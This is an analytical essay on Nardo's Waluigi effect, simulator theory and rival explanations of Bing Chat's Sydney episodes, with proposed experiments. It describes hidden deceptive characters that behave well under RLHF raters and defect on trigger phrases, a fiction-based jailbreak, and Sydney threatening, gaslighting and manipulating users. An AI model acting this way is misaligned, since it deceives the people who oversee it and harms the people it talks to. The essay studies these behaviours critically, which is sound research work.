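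This explains better than the bit count why full inversions might be special. Authors choose an antagonist who is the hero's opposite in many ways at once far more often than one who differs in 37 traits out of 100. If stories contain more traitors than secret benefactors, it also explains why apparent heroes would turn out to be villains more often than the reverse.

However, Cruella is a different person from Anita. Her arrival doesn't make Anita cruel, and if anything it gives Anita an occasion to be kind. In a conversation with a chatbot, the antagonist might most naturally be the user, or a third party whom the two discuss. One commenter on Nardo's post noted that if Bob openly opposes a waluigi in the same story, he becomes much less likely to be one himself. The argument needs a narrower kind of plot to make the assistant the villain, one in which a trusted character turns out to have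 been false all along. Such plots are familiar but much rarer than plots with antagonists, so the prevalence of antagonists supports Nardo's case less than it seems to.

Much of a model's training text has no plot. Another commenter objected that real conversations don't follow the conventions of fiction, and reported getting fewer waluigis from ChatGPT by setting up the text as a forum thread. Nardo agreed that ChatGPT draws on both kinds of text, but replied that users can steer it toward fiction as easily as toward forums, and that real forums also have waluigis, though less cartoonish ones. A further reply attributed the problem to a shortage of examples. In early 2023 the training text contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so a model had to infer what they were like from people and fictional characters. With enough transcripts in which the assistant stays in character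 and recovers from small lapses, a model could learn that assistants are a separate kind of speaker, to which human plots mostly don't apply. The commenter was annoyed that future training text would include Sydney.

Nardo regards the three explanations as versions of the same one, but they imply different waluigis. If rules suggest rule-breakers, Bob secretly eats croissants but may sincerely like bacon. If a few bits are enough to reverse all his traits, he also hates a full English breakfast and is unpatriotic. If a protagonist implies an antagonist, the croissant lover might be a different character.

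### Whether ratings can remove a hidden waluigi

For developers, the most important part of the argument concerns RLHF, which was supposed to do what prompts couldn't. Nardo imagines raters who reward anti-croissant answers. A Bob who openly praises croissants gets low ratings, so training makes him rarer. A Bob who secretly loves croissants believes the breakfast tyranny is interrogating him, so confessing would be out of character. He works diligently because he knows he is being watched, and he gives the same answers as the sincere Bob and gets the same ratings. Nardo concludes that "RLHF selects for the waluigi along with the luigi".

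The core of this argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on simulator theory. Ratings can only separate characters who behave differently in the conversations that raters see, so a waluigi's chance of surviving depends on how rarely it reveals itself. If raters read 10,000 conversations and eliminate any character that slips even once, a waluigi that slips once in 1,000 conversations has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. One that slips once in a million conversations has a 99 per cent chance. Real training is less tidy, but it should also favour waluigis that rarely slip.

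The Picard commenter drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar reasoning, and argued that RLHF penalises all waluigis, though some less than others, because they are by definition more likely than luigis to depart from the rewarded behaviour. Nardo gave some ground in a reply to another comment, agreeing that training must have eliminated waluigis that misbehave half the time. Nardo supposed that the remaining ones are deceptive from the start, each with a different trigger phrase. Most users would never meet such a waluigi, but that is little comfort if a chatbot has millions of users or if some of them are looking for the phrase.

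Nardo also made a much stronger claim, that RLHF "might be making the chatbots worse". The LessWrong user cfoster0 objected that good ratings for deceptive characters are not enough to show this. A character that behaves like the luigi for a while, then defects and rants about toaster ovens, would also get good ratings while it behaved, yet nobody worries that RLHF is making chatbots more like that character. Training only strengthens what influences the text that raters score. If a character never appears in training, or never acts differently from the luigi there, it can't receive any reinforcement that the luigi doesn't, even if it would have been rated well. cfoster0 asked for the causal path by which RLHF makes deceptive characters stronger relative to honest ones.

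Nardo gave two answers. The first was that experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues had shown that RLHF makes simulacra more deceptive. Whether they did depends on what the experiments measured. The second was a story about a population of 1,000 simulacra with various goals, in which RLHF kills off the ones that behave badly and the others see this and become deceptive to save themselves. Nardo said that readers could probably ignore this story if nobody managed to translate it into the mechanics of training.

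The translation looks difficult. The survivors in the story watch what happens to the others and change their plans, but a simulacrum exists only in the text that the model is continuing, and can't see other training conversations in which a different character got a low rating. One reader objected that there is no population to select from, because fine-tuning gradually shifts a single set of beliefs the model has about who is speaking. Another pointed out that the training isn't part of Bob's story. Bob may fear the breakfast police, but he has no reason to know that the raters exist. This reader made an exception for future systems that know they are in training and take that into account, because behaving well while watched would be an ordinary strategy for them and would not require a dystopian plot.

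cfoster0's question does not rule out a milder version of the claim. A participant in the same thread restated Nardo's picture with a third character, Bowser, the undisguised villain of the Mario games. Before training, the model gives equal weight to Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser. RLHF eliminates Bowser and leaves the other two with half the weight each. The waluigi's weight rises from a third to a half because Bowser is gone, without any reinforcement that the luigi didn't also get. The total weight of bad characters falls from two thirds to a half. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a concealed villain is than an obvious one. A developer who tests the chatbot for open villainy would see that Bowser is gone but not that the waluigi has gained weight.

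Nardo went further, concluding that if the theory is right, RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) and is probably making a catastrophe more likely. One early commenter called this extreme and unsupported by the arguments in the post. The limits of ratings justify the view that RLHF alone can't guarantee a well-behaved chatbot. But to show that it raises the risk of catastrophe, Nardo would need the causal path that cfoster0 asked for. Nardo also cited successful jailbreaks, in which users get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. These show that users can elicit a rule-breaking character, but not whether training made that any easier.

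### What counts as the opposite

The most concrete attempt at a causal explanation came from a commenter who considered the network itself rather than the characters it simulates. Suppose part of a model responds to an internal quantity X that is positive in every training conversation. When X is positive, this part produces good behaviour, so RLHF strengthens it. Because X is never negative in training, nothing corrects what the part would do in that case, which might be the reverse. An unusual input could later make X negative. In this scenario, RLHF could build a waluigi by accident while rewarding only good behaviour, and no character would need to plan anything. The commenter called this a concrete conjecture that might turn out false.

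The commenter had already checked some parts of it. In one test, an AI agent trained on CartPole, a toy task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, was given an extra input and became incompetent when that input was far from its value in training. The commenter had also found neurons in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that normally took only small negative values but could become positive with the right prompt.

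Another participant replied that a waluigi must be as skilled as the luigi but have the opposite aim, so incompetence does not qualify. If skilled good behaviour is +Y, incompetence is 0 and a waluigi is −Y. A CartPole waluigi would be expert at knocking poles over, not merely unable to balance them. The distinction matters for the conjecture because networks often fail on inputs unlike anything in their training, usually by producing nonsense or acting clumsily. Confused answers from a chatbot outside its training are therefore no evidence for a waluigi, but fluent and consistent hostility is better evidence because it takes some skill. The commenter accepted the point and planned a proof of concept, but the hard part was getting access to the parameters of a model trained with RLHF.

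Even when malice and clumsiness are treated separately, many properties have no single opposite. A follow-up post on LessWrong later in 2023 gave the example of a Christian preacher, whose opposite could be a Satanist preacher, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist. A therapist's opposite could be a client, or someone who covertly attacks other people's mental health. A chatbot that answers every question with the same two words seems to have no opposite except a chatbot that doesn't do this. The follow-up therefore proposed replacing Nardo's "exact opposite" with a "human-intuitive opposite", one that people would recognise and that a model could have learned from their writing.

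This fits the argument from stories, since an author's idea of the hero's opposite is already a human intuition, but it fits the bit count less well. If "reverse every sign" could mean a Satanist or a scientist, the instruction needs extra bits to specify which one. The follow-up also doubted that the effect applies to simple traits. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how kind and unkind people sound and can play either on request, so training it to be kind shouldn't make unkindness any easier to elicit. On this view, the effect should appear only after a developer has put a lot of work into an elaborate character that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to produce.

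Replacing "exact" with "intuitive" makes the claim more believable, but it also makes it harder to say in advance what would count against it. For example, Microsoft instructed Sydney to give positive and engaging replies, and its behavior when it called Curious_Evolver unreasonable and stubborn can fairly be called the opposite. Its behavior with Roose is harder to classify. It told him it loved him and returned to the subject whenever he tried to change it, which seems more like an engaging assistant that didn't know when to stop than the opposite of one.

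## Other explanations of Sydney

ChatGPT had been public for ten weeks when Microsoft launched Bing Chat. Users had found ways to make ChatGPT break its rules, but it didn't argue with people about the date or tell them that they didn't love their wives, as Bing Chat did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, found this puzzling in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, because the two chatbots seemed closely related. An explanation of Sydney therefore has to account for this difference. Simulator theory alone doesn't, since it applies equally to both chatbots.

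### Unfinished training

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the most detailed explanation in a February 2023 LessWrong comment. Gwern proposed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early GPT-4 without the RLHF that shaped ChatGPT, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, wrote that this matched some of his suspicions.

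Gwern argued partly from time and incentives. Collecting ratings and getting RLHF to work is slow, Microsoft wanted to launch before Google did, and OpenAI had little reason to hand over years of user feedback. Gwern also relied on a talk at the launch event by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI. Bird described a system in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing, and a second system that labelled the results automatically, but she never mentioned reinforcement learning. This omission is weak evidence, because she did say that Microsoft and OpenAI were improving the model "through fine-tuning", a term many practitioners also use for RLHF.

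The hypothesis predicts that a model trained only on examples of good dialogues won't learn how to recover from a bad reply, because the examples contain none. Once a bad reply is in the text, the conversation no longer resembles those examples, and the model falls back on pre-training, where one insult tends to follow another. As an illustration, if each reply had a 2 per cent chance of going wrong and the model never recovered, 90 per cent of conversations would have no bad replies after five replies, but only about 30 per cent would after sixty. RLHF should help, because raters score replies that the model itself produced, including the bad ones. Gwern contrasted Sydney, which grew wilder, with ChatGPT, which tended to return to its usual manner.

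Sydney's repetitiveness also fits, since base models often repeat themselves and raters tend to punish this. A LessWrong commenter who had tested OpenAI's models found that some of those trained as assistants were sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, while none of the base models were. Sydney was willing to contradict Curious_Evolver, but Gwern thought the evidence on sycophancy was ambiguous because Sydney was polite and cooperative until someone started an argument.

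OpenAI staff later gave a similar description of GPT-4 as it first emerged from training. Dave Willner, the company's head of trust and safety, told The Atlantic that the model tended to be "a bit of a mirror". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said the model's dating advice could be manipulative. OpenAI had since used ratings from hundreds of human testers to remove some of this behaviour.

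### How firm the confirmation is

Gwern later added a note to the comment, claiming confirmation that Sydney was a GPT-4 without RLHF. Only the identification as GPT-4 is firm. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced the model, Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used "an early version" of GPT-4, as GeekWire reported. His statement doesn't describe that version's training.

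Gwern relied mainly on a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report to argue that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, OpenAI staff had warned Microsoft about the risk of releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without training it more. Gwern called this further proof. But the passage doesn't mention RLHF, and a model that has had some RLHF can still need more.

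On the other side, Charles Duhigg wrote in The New Yorker, after the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, that Microsoft had itself applied RLHF to its copy of GPT-4. Hundreds of workers put questions to the model and chose the better of two answers. Gwern didn't know how to reconcile this with Sydney's behaviour, but suggested that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft might have confused the order of events and that the RLHF came after the scandal. Gwern also admitted that Microsoft might have used RLHF so incompetently that nobody noticed.

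Asked what the new switch between conversation styles changed, Mikhail Parakhin tweeted on 1 March 2023 that the changes included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was therefore using some RLHF about three weeks after the launch. Gwern read the wording as a hint that earlier versions had not used RLHF, but Parakhin didn't say that.

The dates make it plausible that Sydney ran on a half-finished model. OnMSFT's *Microsoft opens up about Prometheus, the model powering Bing Chat* (2023) reports that, according to Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, the company first saw the new model in the summer of 2022. OpenAI finished the main training that August and then spent about six months refining GPT-4 with human feedback. Microsoft could have received improved versions during those months, but nobody has published which one it used. It is well established that Sydney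 was an early version of GPT-4. It probably had less RLHF than ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it had none.

### A bigger model, or the wrong ratings

Hubinger, who had collected the screenshots, was surprised at how poor Sydney's fine-tuning seemed. He raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat used a larger model than ChatGPT and that failures that look agentic are harder to remove from larger, more capable models. In such failures, a chatbot seems to be protecting itself or pursuing a goal. He cited experiments he had done with Ethan Perez and colleagues as support.

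If he was right, the same training should leave more hostility in a large model than in a small one, and the problem should grow with each generation. To test this, a researcher would have to train models of several sizes in the same way. Sydney and ChatGPT can't serve as that comparison, because they also differed in their training, system prompts and web access. Bing's later history counts against the strongest version of the worry. Gwern observed that Sydney eventually disappeared and that its replacement behaved much more like a model with ordinary RLHF. If the replacement was also a GPT-4, it was possible to remove the behaviour from a model of that size, though it may still have been harder than in a smaller one.

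Marcus started from four possibilities listed by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Microsoft might have released a new model without guardrails, found ChatGPT's filter too annoying for a search engine, switched the filter off to learn from testers, or relied on the system prompt to control the model's behavior. Marcus added his own suspicion that Microsoft might have put RLHF made for an older model on top of the new one, and that it hadn't worked. He compared this to DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which set records at Breakout but failed when the paddle was a few pixels higher.

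RLHF uses a second model to predict ratings, and that model could fail in this way. If it has learned only from ratings of an older model's replies, its predictions may be wrong for a new model's replies, which can be fluent and manipulative in ways the raters never saw. The problem would then be the old ratings rather than the new model's size, and fresh ratings should fix it. Marcus found even this alarming, because it would mean that a safe chatbot gives no assurance about its next version.

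One suggestion under Hubinger's post, nearly the reverse of Gwern's, was that Microsoft might have pushed the model too hard toward high predicted ratings, which can also produce a strange, exaggerated personality. A screenshot of Sydney behaving this way is therefore consistent with both too little RLHF and too much.

### A personality with an edge

In February 2023 another LessWrong commenter guessed that Microsoft had deliberately trained an unusual character and had chosen its traits badly. Three years later, Parakhin partly confirmed this. He told the podcast Latent Space that his team had deliberately put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality. He had learned the value of this at the Russian company Yandex, where he had worked on an assistant called Alice. The team wanted Sydney to be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that draws people in.

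Unlike the other accounts, this explains why Sydney's manner was so recognisable from one user to the next. The leaked system prompt also encouraged a strong personality. It told Sydney to give entertaining and engaging replies, required its reasoning to be "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible", and warned it about users who might try to manipulate it. One commenter thought the warning had made Sydney aggressive. Parakhin also hinted on Twitter that the real prompt contained sample conversations, which the leaked rules lack. If Sydney was curt with a difficult user in one of those, the quarrel over *Avatar* would be much easier to explain.

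An edgy personality can explain why Sydney was assertive and emotional, but Parakhin's account has to be combined with one of the others to explain why Sydney went as far as telling a married journalist that his wife didn't love him. Parakhin himself wrote in February 2023 that this kind of problem was "a genuine surprise".

Parakhin also remembered that the first version of Sydney in India ran on Turing-Megatron, an older model that Microsoft had built with Nvidia, and that testers were already complaining that it was gaslighting them. If he has the order of events right, neither the size of GPT-4 nor the way Microsoft trained it is necessary for that behaviour. However, people familiar with the early work told The Verge that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, which is about when Deepa Gupta complained. This is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's account, which he gave from memory.

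### Users, search results and improvised theatre

Microsoft's executives mostly blamed the conversations. Fortune (2023) quoted one of them, Kevin Scott, as saying that the more a user teases the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Sean McGregor (2023) gave the fullest version of this view in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, on the AI Incident Database's blog. He argued that a chatbot accepts and adds to all the text in front of it, as improv performers do with a partner's premise under the rule "Yes, and".

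In Roose's conversation, Microsoft's hidden rules set up a cheerful search assistant. Roose then introduced a dark hidden self, and the model had to produce a character with both sides. Each further question about the shadow self added more dark text, until that text outweighed the rules. McGregor wrote that Microsoft had created Sydney and Roose had made it "Sydney noir". He also suggested why the chatbot sometimes asked to change the subject. If the safety filter's notice became part of the conversation, the model would treat it as its own reply and continue as someone who had just refused.

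McGregor used ChatGPT to show how easily a conversation can override an instruction. He told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. He then typed "Shave and a haircut", the first half of an old musical joke, and it completed the joke with "two bits".

The comparison with improv fits the shadow self better than what came later. After the declaration of love, Roose kept trying to change the subject, and a good improviser would have followed him. McGregor claimed that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet can explain every reply in the transcript. That explanation is too easy, because people have written almost everything on the internet and its statistics could therefore fit nearly any reply.

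Steering by users also doesn't explain why ChatGPT behaved better. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the prompts in Hubinger's collection would not have made ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, respond anything like this. Users basically had to ask those chatbots for an evil character to get malice. The commenter compared Sydney's users to people poking someone's known sore spot, rather than programming a reaction. Steering can only be part of the explanation, since the model must also have been unusually easy to steer toward malice.

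Parakhin offered a more mechanical account on Twitter. In long conversations, he wrote, the model lost track of who had said what, and sometimes predicted the user's next message when it should have been replying. A user who kept writing rude things would then get rude replies. If he was right, Sydney should often have used its users' own words, as it did with Roose. But his account doesn't fit the quarrel over *Avatar*, where the user hadn't been rude to Sydney first.

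Search results could also steer the model, because Bing picked up popular tweets within hours. Gwern pointed out that asking Sydney about itself might therefore feed it descriptions of its most outrageous replies. New outrageous replies would then attract more coverage. Gwern warned that anything Sydney wrote about itself after 16 February might reflect comments on LessWrong, including Gwern's own.

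The publicity explanation fits the threat to von Hagen, which followed a search for his name. Publicity may have made Sydney's hostility worse, but it can't have created it, because Gupta's complaint dates from November 2022, before Sydney became famous. The *Avatar* quarrel also came before most of the press coverage, and it started with a question about cinema times.

### Acting out a story

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky considered whether Sydney was an early case of the danger he had been writing about, in which an AI system develops goals of its own during ambitious trial-and-error training. He had no access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles. His best guess was that it was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He drew on Gwern's explanation of why ChatGPT didn't do the same, and thought the problem might be easy to fix. He was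 more worried that nobody could clearly explain the behaviour.

A reader of Hubinger's post proposed a way to test whether Bing Chat was pursuing a goal or acting out a story. A chatbot with a goal should use any means it has to achieve it, while one acting out a story should do what suits the scene. In the test, the user would tell Bing Chat that he had a rare condition and would kill himself if he saw the name of the lead actor in *Transformers*, and would then provoke it by discussing prompt injection. If the chatbot wanted to hurt him, it would only have to write the name. Someone tried this in about five conversations. In most of them the chatbot became annoyed, and sometimes angry and betrayed, and ended the conversation. It never wrote the name. About five attempts with such a contrived premise don't prove much, but the result is more consistent with a character who takes offence than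 with one who is trying to do harm.

Karnofsky's and McGregor's readings both amount to simulator theory in everyday language. Gwern's hypothesis also fits the theory. Gwern described a base model as modelling "all possible agents, including all the wackiest people online", and thought that Microsoft's light training had left the model able to produce any of them. Parakhin's account of a deliberately edgy personality is compatible with the theory but doesn't need it. Two other explanations compete with the theory. One is that the model had acquired goals of its own, which Hubinger's worry about agentic failures leaves open. The other is that it had merely learned bad habits of reply, with no character behind them.

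These explanations weaken the case for the Waluigi effect more than the case for simulator theory. If Microsoft wanted an edgy character, Sydney may have been an exaggerated version of that intended character, or luigi. If Sydney had little or no RLHF, its behavior can't show that RLHF creates waluigis. In that case, the comparison with ChatGPT would even be slight evidence against Nardo's claim, because ChatGPT had more RLHF and behaved better. Nardo's claim also covers prompts and other fine-tuning, so Sydney could still be the waluigi of its written instructions. Otherwise, it is an example of how a lightly trained simulator behaves when people pressure it.

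### How much one episode can prove

Bayes' rule shows how far an episode like this should change anyone's mind. For two competing explanations, it can take the form

odds afterwards = odds before × P(episode | simulator theory) / P(episode | plain bad training)

where each P is the probability of the episode if that explanation is true. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. "Plain bad training" has to mean bad habits without any simulated character, since an account that is itself a version of simulator theory can't be weighed against it.

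If, for illustration, simulator theory made an episode like Sydney 50 per cent likely and bad training made it 40 per cent likely, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations would end with odds of 5 to 4 for simulator theory, a probability of about 56 per cent. The episode would fit simulator theory, but it would be only weak evidence for the theory, because bad training would have made the episode almost as likely.

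Ten independent episodes that each provided this much evidence would raise even odds to about 9 to 1. The three famous conversations aren't independent, because they came from the same system within three days. If something unusual about that system caused one of them, it probably caused the others.

The number of users weakens the evidence further. If one explanation implies a hostile outburst in every 10,000 conversations and the other in every 100,000, a million conversations with testers would almost certainly include at least one outburst under either explanation. Observing that an outburst occurred therefore gives a likelihood ratio very close to 1. The rate of outbursts would easily distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders would need Microsoft's logs to measure it, and none of the accounts above predicts a particular rate.

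### Details that discriminate better

Rudeness is poor evidence because every account predicts some of it. A reply that does the opposite of a particular instruction is more informative, even if it is less shocking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a waluigi would do this in 30 per cent of bad conversations and a badly trained model would do it by chance in 3 per cent. Each clear case would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the waluigi.

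Roose's transcript contains the best candidate. In its confession, the chatbot revealed its secret name and disowned the qualities its rules required. But Roose had already asked it to speak as a shadow self that might want to change its rules. McGregor's account predicts an inversion after such a request, so the ratio is much lower than it would be if Sydney had done this unprompted.

The other two conversations look less like inversion. Nardo's waluigi is a rebel who pretends to accept the rules, whereas Sydney defended its rules overzealously against von Hagen and insisted to Curious_Evolver that it had been good. A simpler explanation would be that Microsoft had made the character assertive and then told it to keep its rules confidential and permanent.

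Bing became calmer after Microsoft made several changes at once, which is consistent with nearly all of these explanations. Within a month of the launch, Microsoft had shortened the conversations and, by Parakhin's account, had also changed the prompts and the models. It had practical reasons to make these changes together, but an experimenter with the February model could have learned much more by changing one thing at a time. If deleting the rules about secrecy and manipulation had made Sydney friendly, the prompt would be the likely cause. If more RLHF had made Sydney friendly with the same prompt, that would support Gwern's explanation.

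## Can the claim be tested at all?

None of the explanations of Sydney predicted how often the chatbot would turn hostile, which is one reason the episodes settled so little. Nardo's theory has a similar weakness, and several readers asked what it predicts. The answer depends on the claim. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023), a follow-up on LessWrong, separates the Waluigi effect from two other claims in Nardo's post: the attractor conjecture, which holds that conversations tend to fall into the waluigi and stay there, and the claim about RLHF and hidden waluigis. All three claims draw on simulator theory, which has its own critics.

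### Waluigis that never show themselves

A chatbot that has been polite for a year could be a luigi, or a waluigi that has so far acted like one. A believer in the theory can therefore count a later insult as confirmation without counting continued politeness as evidence against it.

This problem is more serious the less often the waluigi is supposed to slip. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a luigi, which never insults anyone, or a waluigi, which insults someone in one conversation in 1,000. After 3,000 polite conversations, the probability that it is a waluigi has dropped to about 5 per cent. If the waluigi slips only once in a million conversations, the probability is still almost 50 per cent, and if it responds only to a secret phrase, the probability stays at 50 per cent until somebody types the phrase. Nardo's retreat to waluigis with trigger phrases therefore made the claim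 much harder to refute. A long record of politeness fits such a waluigi no better than it fits cfoster0's character who will one day rant about toaster ovens.

Bad behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* pointed out that fiction also has many good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo agreed that the mixture would contain double agents, triple agents and so on without limit, and guessed that their combined weight was "pretty small". Every possible sequence of good and bad replies would then fit some character. The theory's predictions therefore depend entirely on the weights, and Nardo had no measurements of them.

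### Explaining every change of tone

Nardo treated successful jailbreaks as evidence for the theory. In one that Nardo wrote, rebels free a prisoner called Chad McCool from a dictatorship run by OpenAI, and Chad then says things that OpenAI's policy forbids. A commenter called the idea "eminently testable" and tried the same opening on ChatGPT. Chad explained how to hotwire a car but warned that this was illegal. The commenter then added a scene in which Chad had to prove his loyalty by discussing a forbidden topic. ChatGPT refused, speaking as a language model rather than as Chad.

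The commenter wondered whether OpenAI had patched the trick. Nardo argued that characters in real stories don't have to prove their loyalty twice on one page, so the text no longer resembled fan fiction and the model became more likely to break character. Nardo admitted that this was hard to explain and added, "I might be overfitting here." As it stands, the successful jailbreak counts in the theory's favor, but the failed one doesn't count against it.

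Still, the excuse can be tested. If Nardo is right, jailbreak prompts that resemble published fiction should succeed more often than those that don't. An experimenter could ask readers who don't know the results to rank fifty jailbreak prompts by how much they resemble published fiction, and check whether the ranking predicts which ones succeed. If the ranking didn't predict success, Nardo's explanation would be wrong.

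Simulator theory has a similar problem with hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* shows a model writing reviews of films that don't exist, in the names of characters known for telling the truth. A model simulating those characters should have said that it had never heard of the films. Plain next-token prediction explains the result more easily, because a text that begins like a film review usually goes on to review the film. A defender could answer that the model was simulating someone who writes reviews in a famous character's name and would invent a film to do so. That may be true, but if defenders can choose the simulated author after seeing the text, no text can count against the theory.

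The same post credits Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, with an earlier warning that the simulator framing can mislead people who take it literally. Barnes doubted that it added much to saying that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. In one of Barnes's examples, a prompt announces a blog post, omits it and asks questions about it. The model describes the missing post anyway, perhaps because it learned from web pages whose text had been lost. A supporter of the framing had told Barnes that training could never teach a model to tell this case from a real post, since it simulates a reader either way. Barnes disagreed, because a network works quite differently when it copies a quotation than when it invents one. On this view, examining the inside of the network can answer questions that can't be answered from its text alone.

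A reply to Barnes defended the framing as a corrective that had persuaded people to stop treating GPT-3 as an agent with goals and reminded them that the model learned from many writers instead of one. Those are good reasons to find the framing useful, but they don't mean it can be used to predict when a chatbot will become hostile.

Other critics went further. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that nobody seemed to disagree with Janus's essay, and a commenter replied with examples of people who did. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had written that "the core thesis is wrong". Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, praised the essay for pointing out what earlier speculation had missed, but thought that talk of models "simulating stuff" often gives "a false sense of understanding". The comment also lists critical posts by Barnes and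 Ryan Greenblatt.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that a system can be very good at prediction and still very bad at generating plausible text. Suppose a story has a mathematician name a 200-digit number and then list its prime factors. A model that can't work out the factors can still predict well by spreading its probabilities over all the plausible digits. But when it has to write the story, it picks digits at random and the mathematician gets the factors wrong, even though the character hasn't changed. A chatbot's sudden rudeness could likewise be a bad random sample from a model that has the character right. Anyone who attributes the rudeness to a new character needs a reason to rule this out.

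### Many ways to divide one model

Nardo raised the deepest of these problems in the comments, while describing a planned chapter. A model can be split into a weighted sum of characters in more than one way, which Nardo said makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". The theory is ill-defined if it refers to the characters in a model when nothing determines which ones they are. It is arbitrary if the theorist just chooses a split. It is trivial if every split is allowed, because the whole model then counts as a single character whose output is exactly the model's.

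An example shows how far this goes. Suppose Bob keeps answering questions about breakfast, and the chance that his next answer praises croissants is

(praises so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2)

Bob's chance of praising croissants starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3 after one answer in praise of them and 3/4 after two. Two accounts could explain this. In the first, a single impressionable Bob talks himself into liking croissants. In the second, there are many Bobs, each with his own fixed chance of praising croissants. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally common, and it is uncertain which Bob the model is portraying. Bayes' rule then gives the same three chances. Both accounts give two such answers in a row a probability of 1/3, and they also agree on the probability of every longer conversation.

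Therefore, no transcript can show whether Bob changed his mind or whether the model was inferring who Bob had been all along. Nardo's account takes the second view, that the waluigi was there from the start, but the first view, that a nice chatbot turned nasty, may fit the same text equally well.

Nardo compared this with the preferred-basis problem in quantum mechanics. A quantum state can be written as a sum of simpler states in infinitely many ways, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which sum corresponds to the alternatives people observe. Nardo planned to construct several possible solutions for language models and compare them. Without a solution, a researcher can measure the probability of a reply, but the list of characters behind it is partly a matter of taste.

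This also explains why some readers found the post's mathematical language frustrating. One of them liked the post but wanted phrases such as "the waluigi eigen-simulacra are attractor states of the LLM" grounded in a mechanism that made precise, testable predictions. Nardo replied that the terminology suggested more rigour than the theory had, and hoped people would read it loosely.

### Three versions that could fail

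The objections above apply mainly to claims about which characters are in the model. Nardo also made claims about behaviour, which evidence could show to be false. Another commenter proposed that Nardo register predictions in advance and then test base models and fine-tuned models blind. At least three versions of the claim could be tested this way.

One testable version of the claim takes Nardo's definition literally: after a model is trained toward a trait, the opposite trait is easier to bring out than before. The experimenter gives the same prompts to the model before and after training, and raters who don't know which version wrote each reply count the replies that show the opposite trait. If the trained model shows it no more often than the untrained one, the claim is false for that trait and that training, even though the model may still contain hidden waluigis.

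A rise alone would not confirm the claim because, as the same commenter warned, a more capable model follows all kinds of strange prompts better, including jailbreaks. Suppose a set of prompts produces rudeness 4 times in 100 and pirate talk 10 times in 100 before politeness training, and 12 and 30 times afterwards. Both have tripled, so the model has become better at playing characters in general, and the increase is not specific to rudeness. If pirate talk had stayed at 10, the result would favour Nardo. The commenter also thought the kind of training might matter. In ordinary RLHF, raters mostly compare replies that show slightly more or slightly less of the trait, so the model gets hardly any practice at the opposite. Training that includes deliberate provocation is different, and an experimenter should test it separately. The section "Does training toward a trait make its opposite easier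 to reach?" covers experiments on this version.

The attractor conjecture implies that conversations leave the assistant persona more readily than they return to it. To test this, raters label each reply as good or bad, and the experimenter compares how often a good reply is followed by a bad one with how often a bad reply is followed by a good one. Suppose the chance of leaving the persona is 2 per cent per reply. In a very long conversation, about 95 per cent of replies will be bad if the chance of returning is 0.1 per cent, but only about 4 per cent will be bad if it is 50 per cent. If the chance of returning were at least as high as the chance of leaving, that would count against the conjecture. The user's messages have to be equally neutral before and after the change, since a user who keeps provoking the chatbot would produce the same pattern without any attractor. The evidence is under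 "Do conversations fall into the inverted character and stay there?"

The remaining version concerns the training text. If a model has learned from stories that apparent heroes turn out to be villains, then changing the stories should change the inversions. One commenter asked Nardo whether leaving fiction out would fix the problem or whether the patterns were "baked into our language". An experimenter could train two models on the same text, but remove tales of hidden traitors from one model's copy, and then give both the same assistant training. If they inverted equally often, stories would not be the cause. Adding tales of apparent villains who turn out to be kind should also make it easier to turn a model trained to be unpleasant into a pleasant one. "Do inverted characters come from stories about AI?" covers the work on this.

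Nardo would need to say beforehand which texts matter. Otherwise, because the argument from rules also covers forums and laws, a defender could explain a failed prediction by saying the experimenter had removed the wrong texts. A failed prediction also wouldn't refute the bit-count argument, which doesn't involve plots. Simulator theory could still be true if all three versions failed, because a model could simulate characters without any special tendency to invert them.

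### Personas as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning), Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) make the most developed attempt to give the Waluigi effect a mathematical basis. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens, and define an outcome's value to the agent as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They chose this measure because pre-training adjusts a language model to raise the log-probability of its training text.

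Several such agents can combine into one. Nardo's formula for characters adds their probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. Lee and colleagues use logarithmic pooling, which raises the probabilities to the power of the weights and multiplies them:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … / Z

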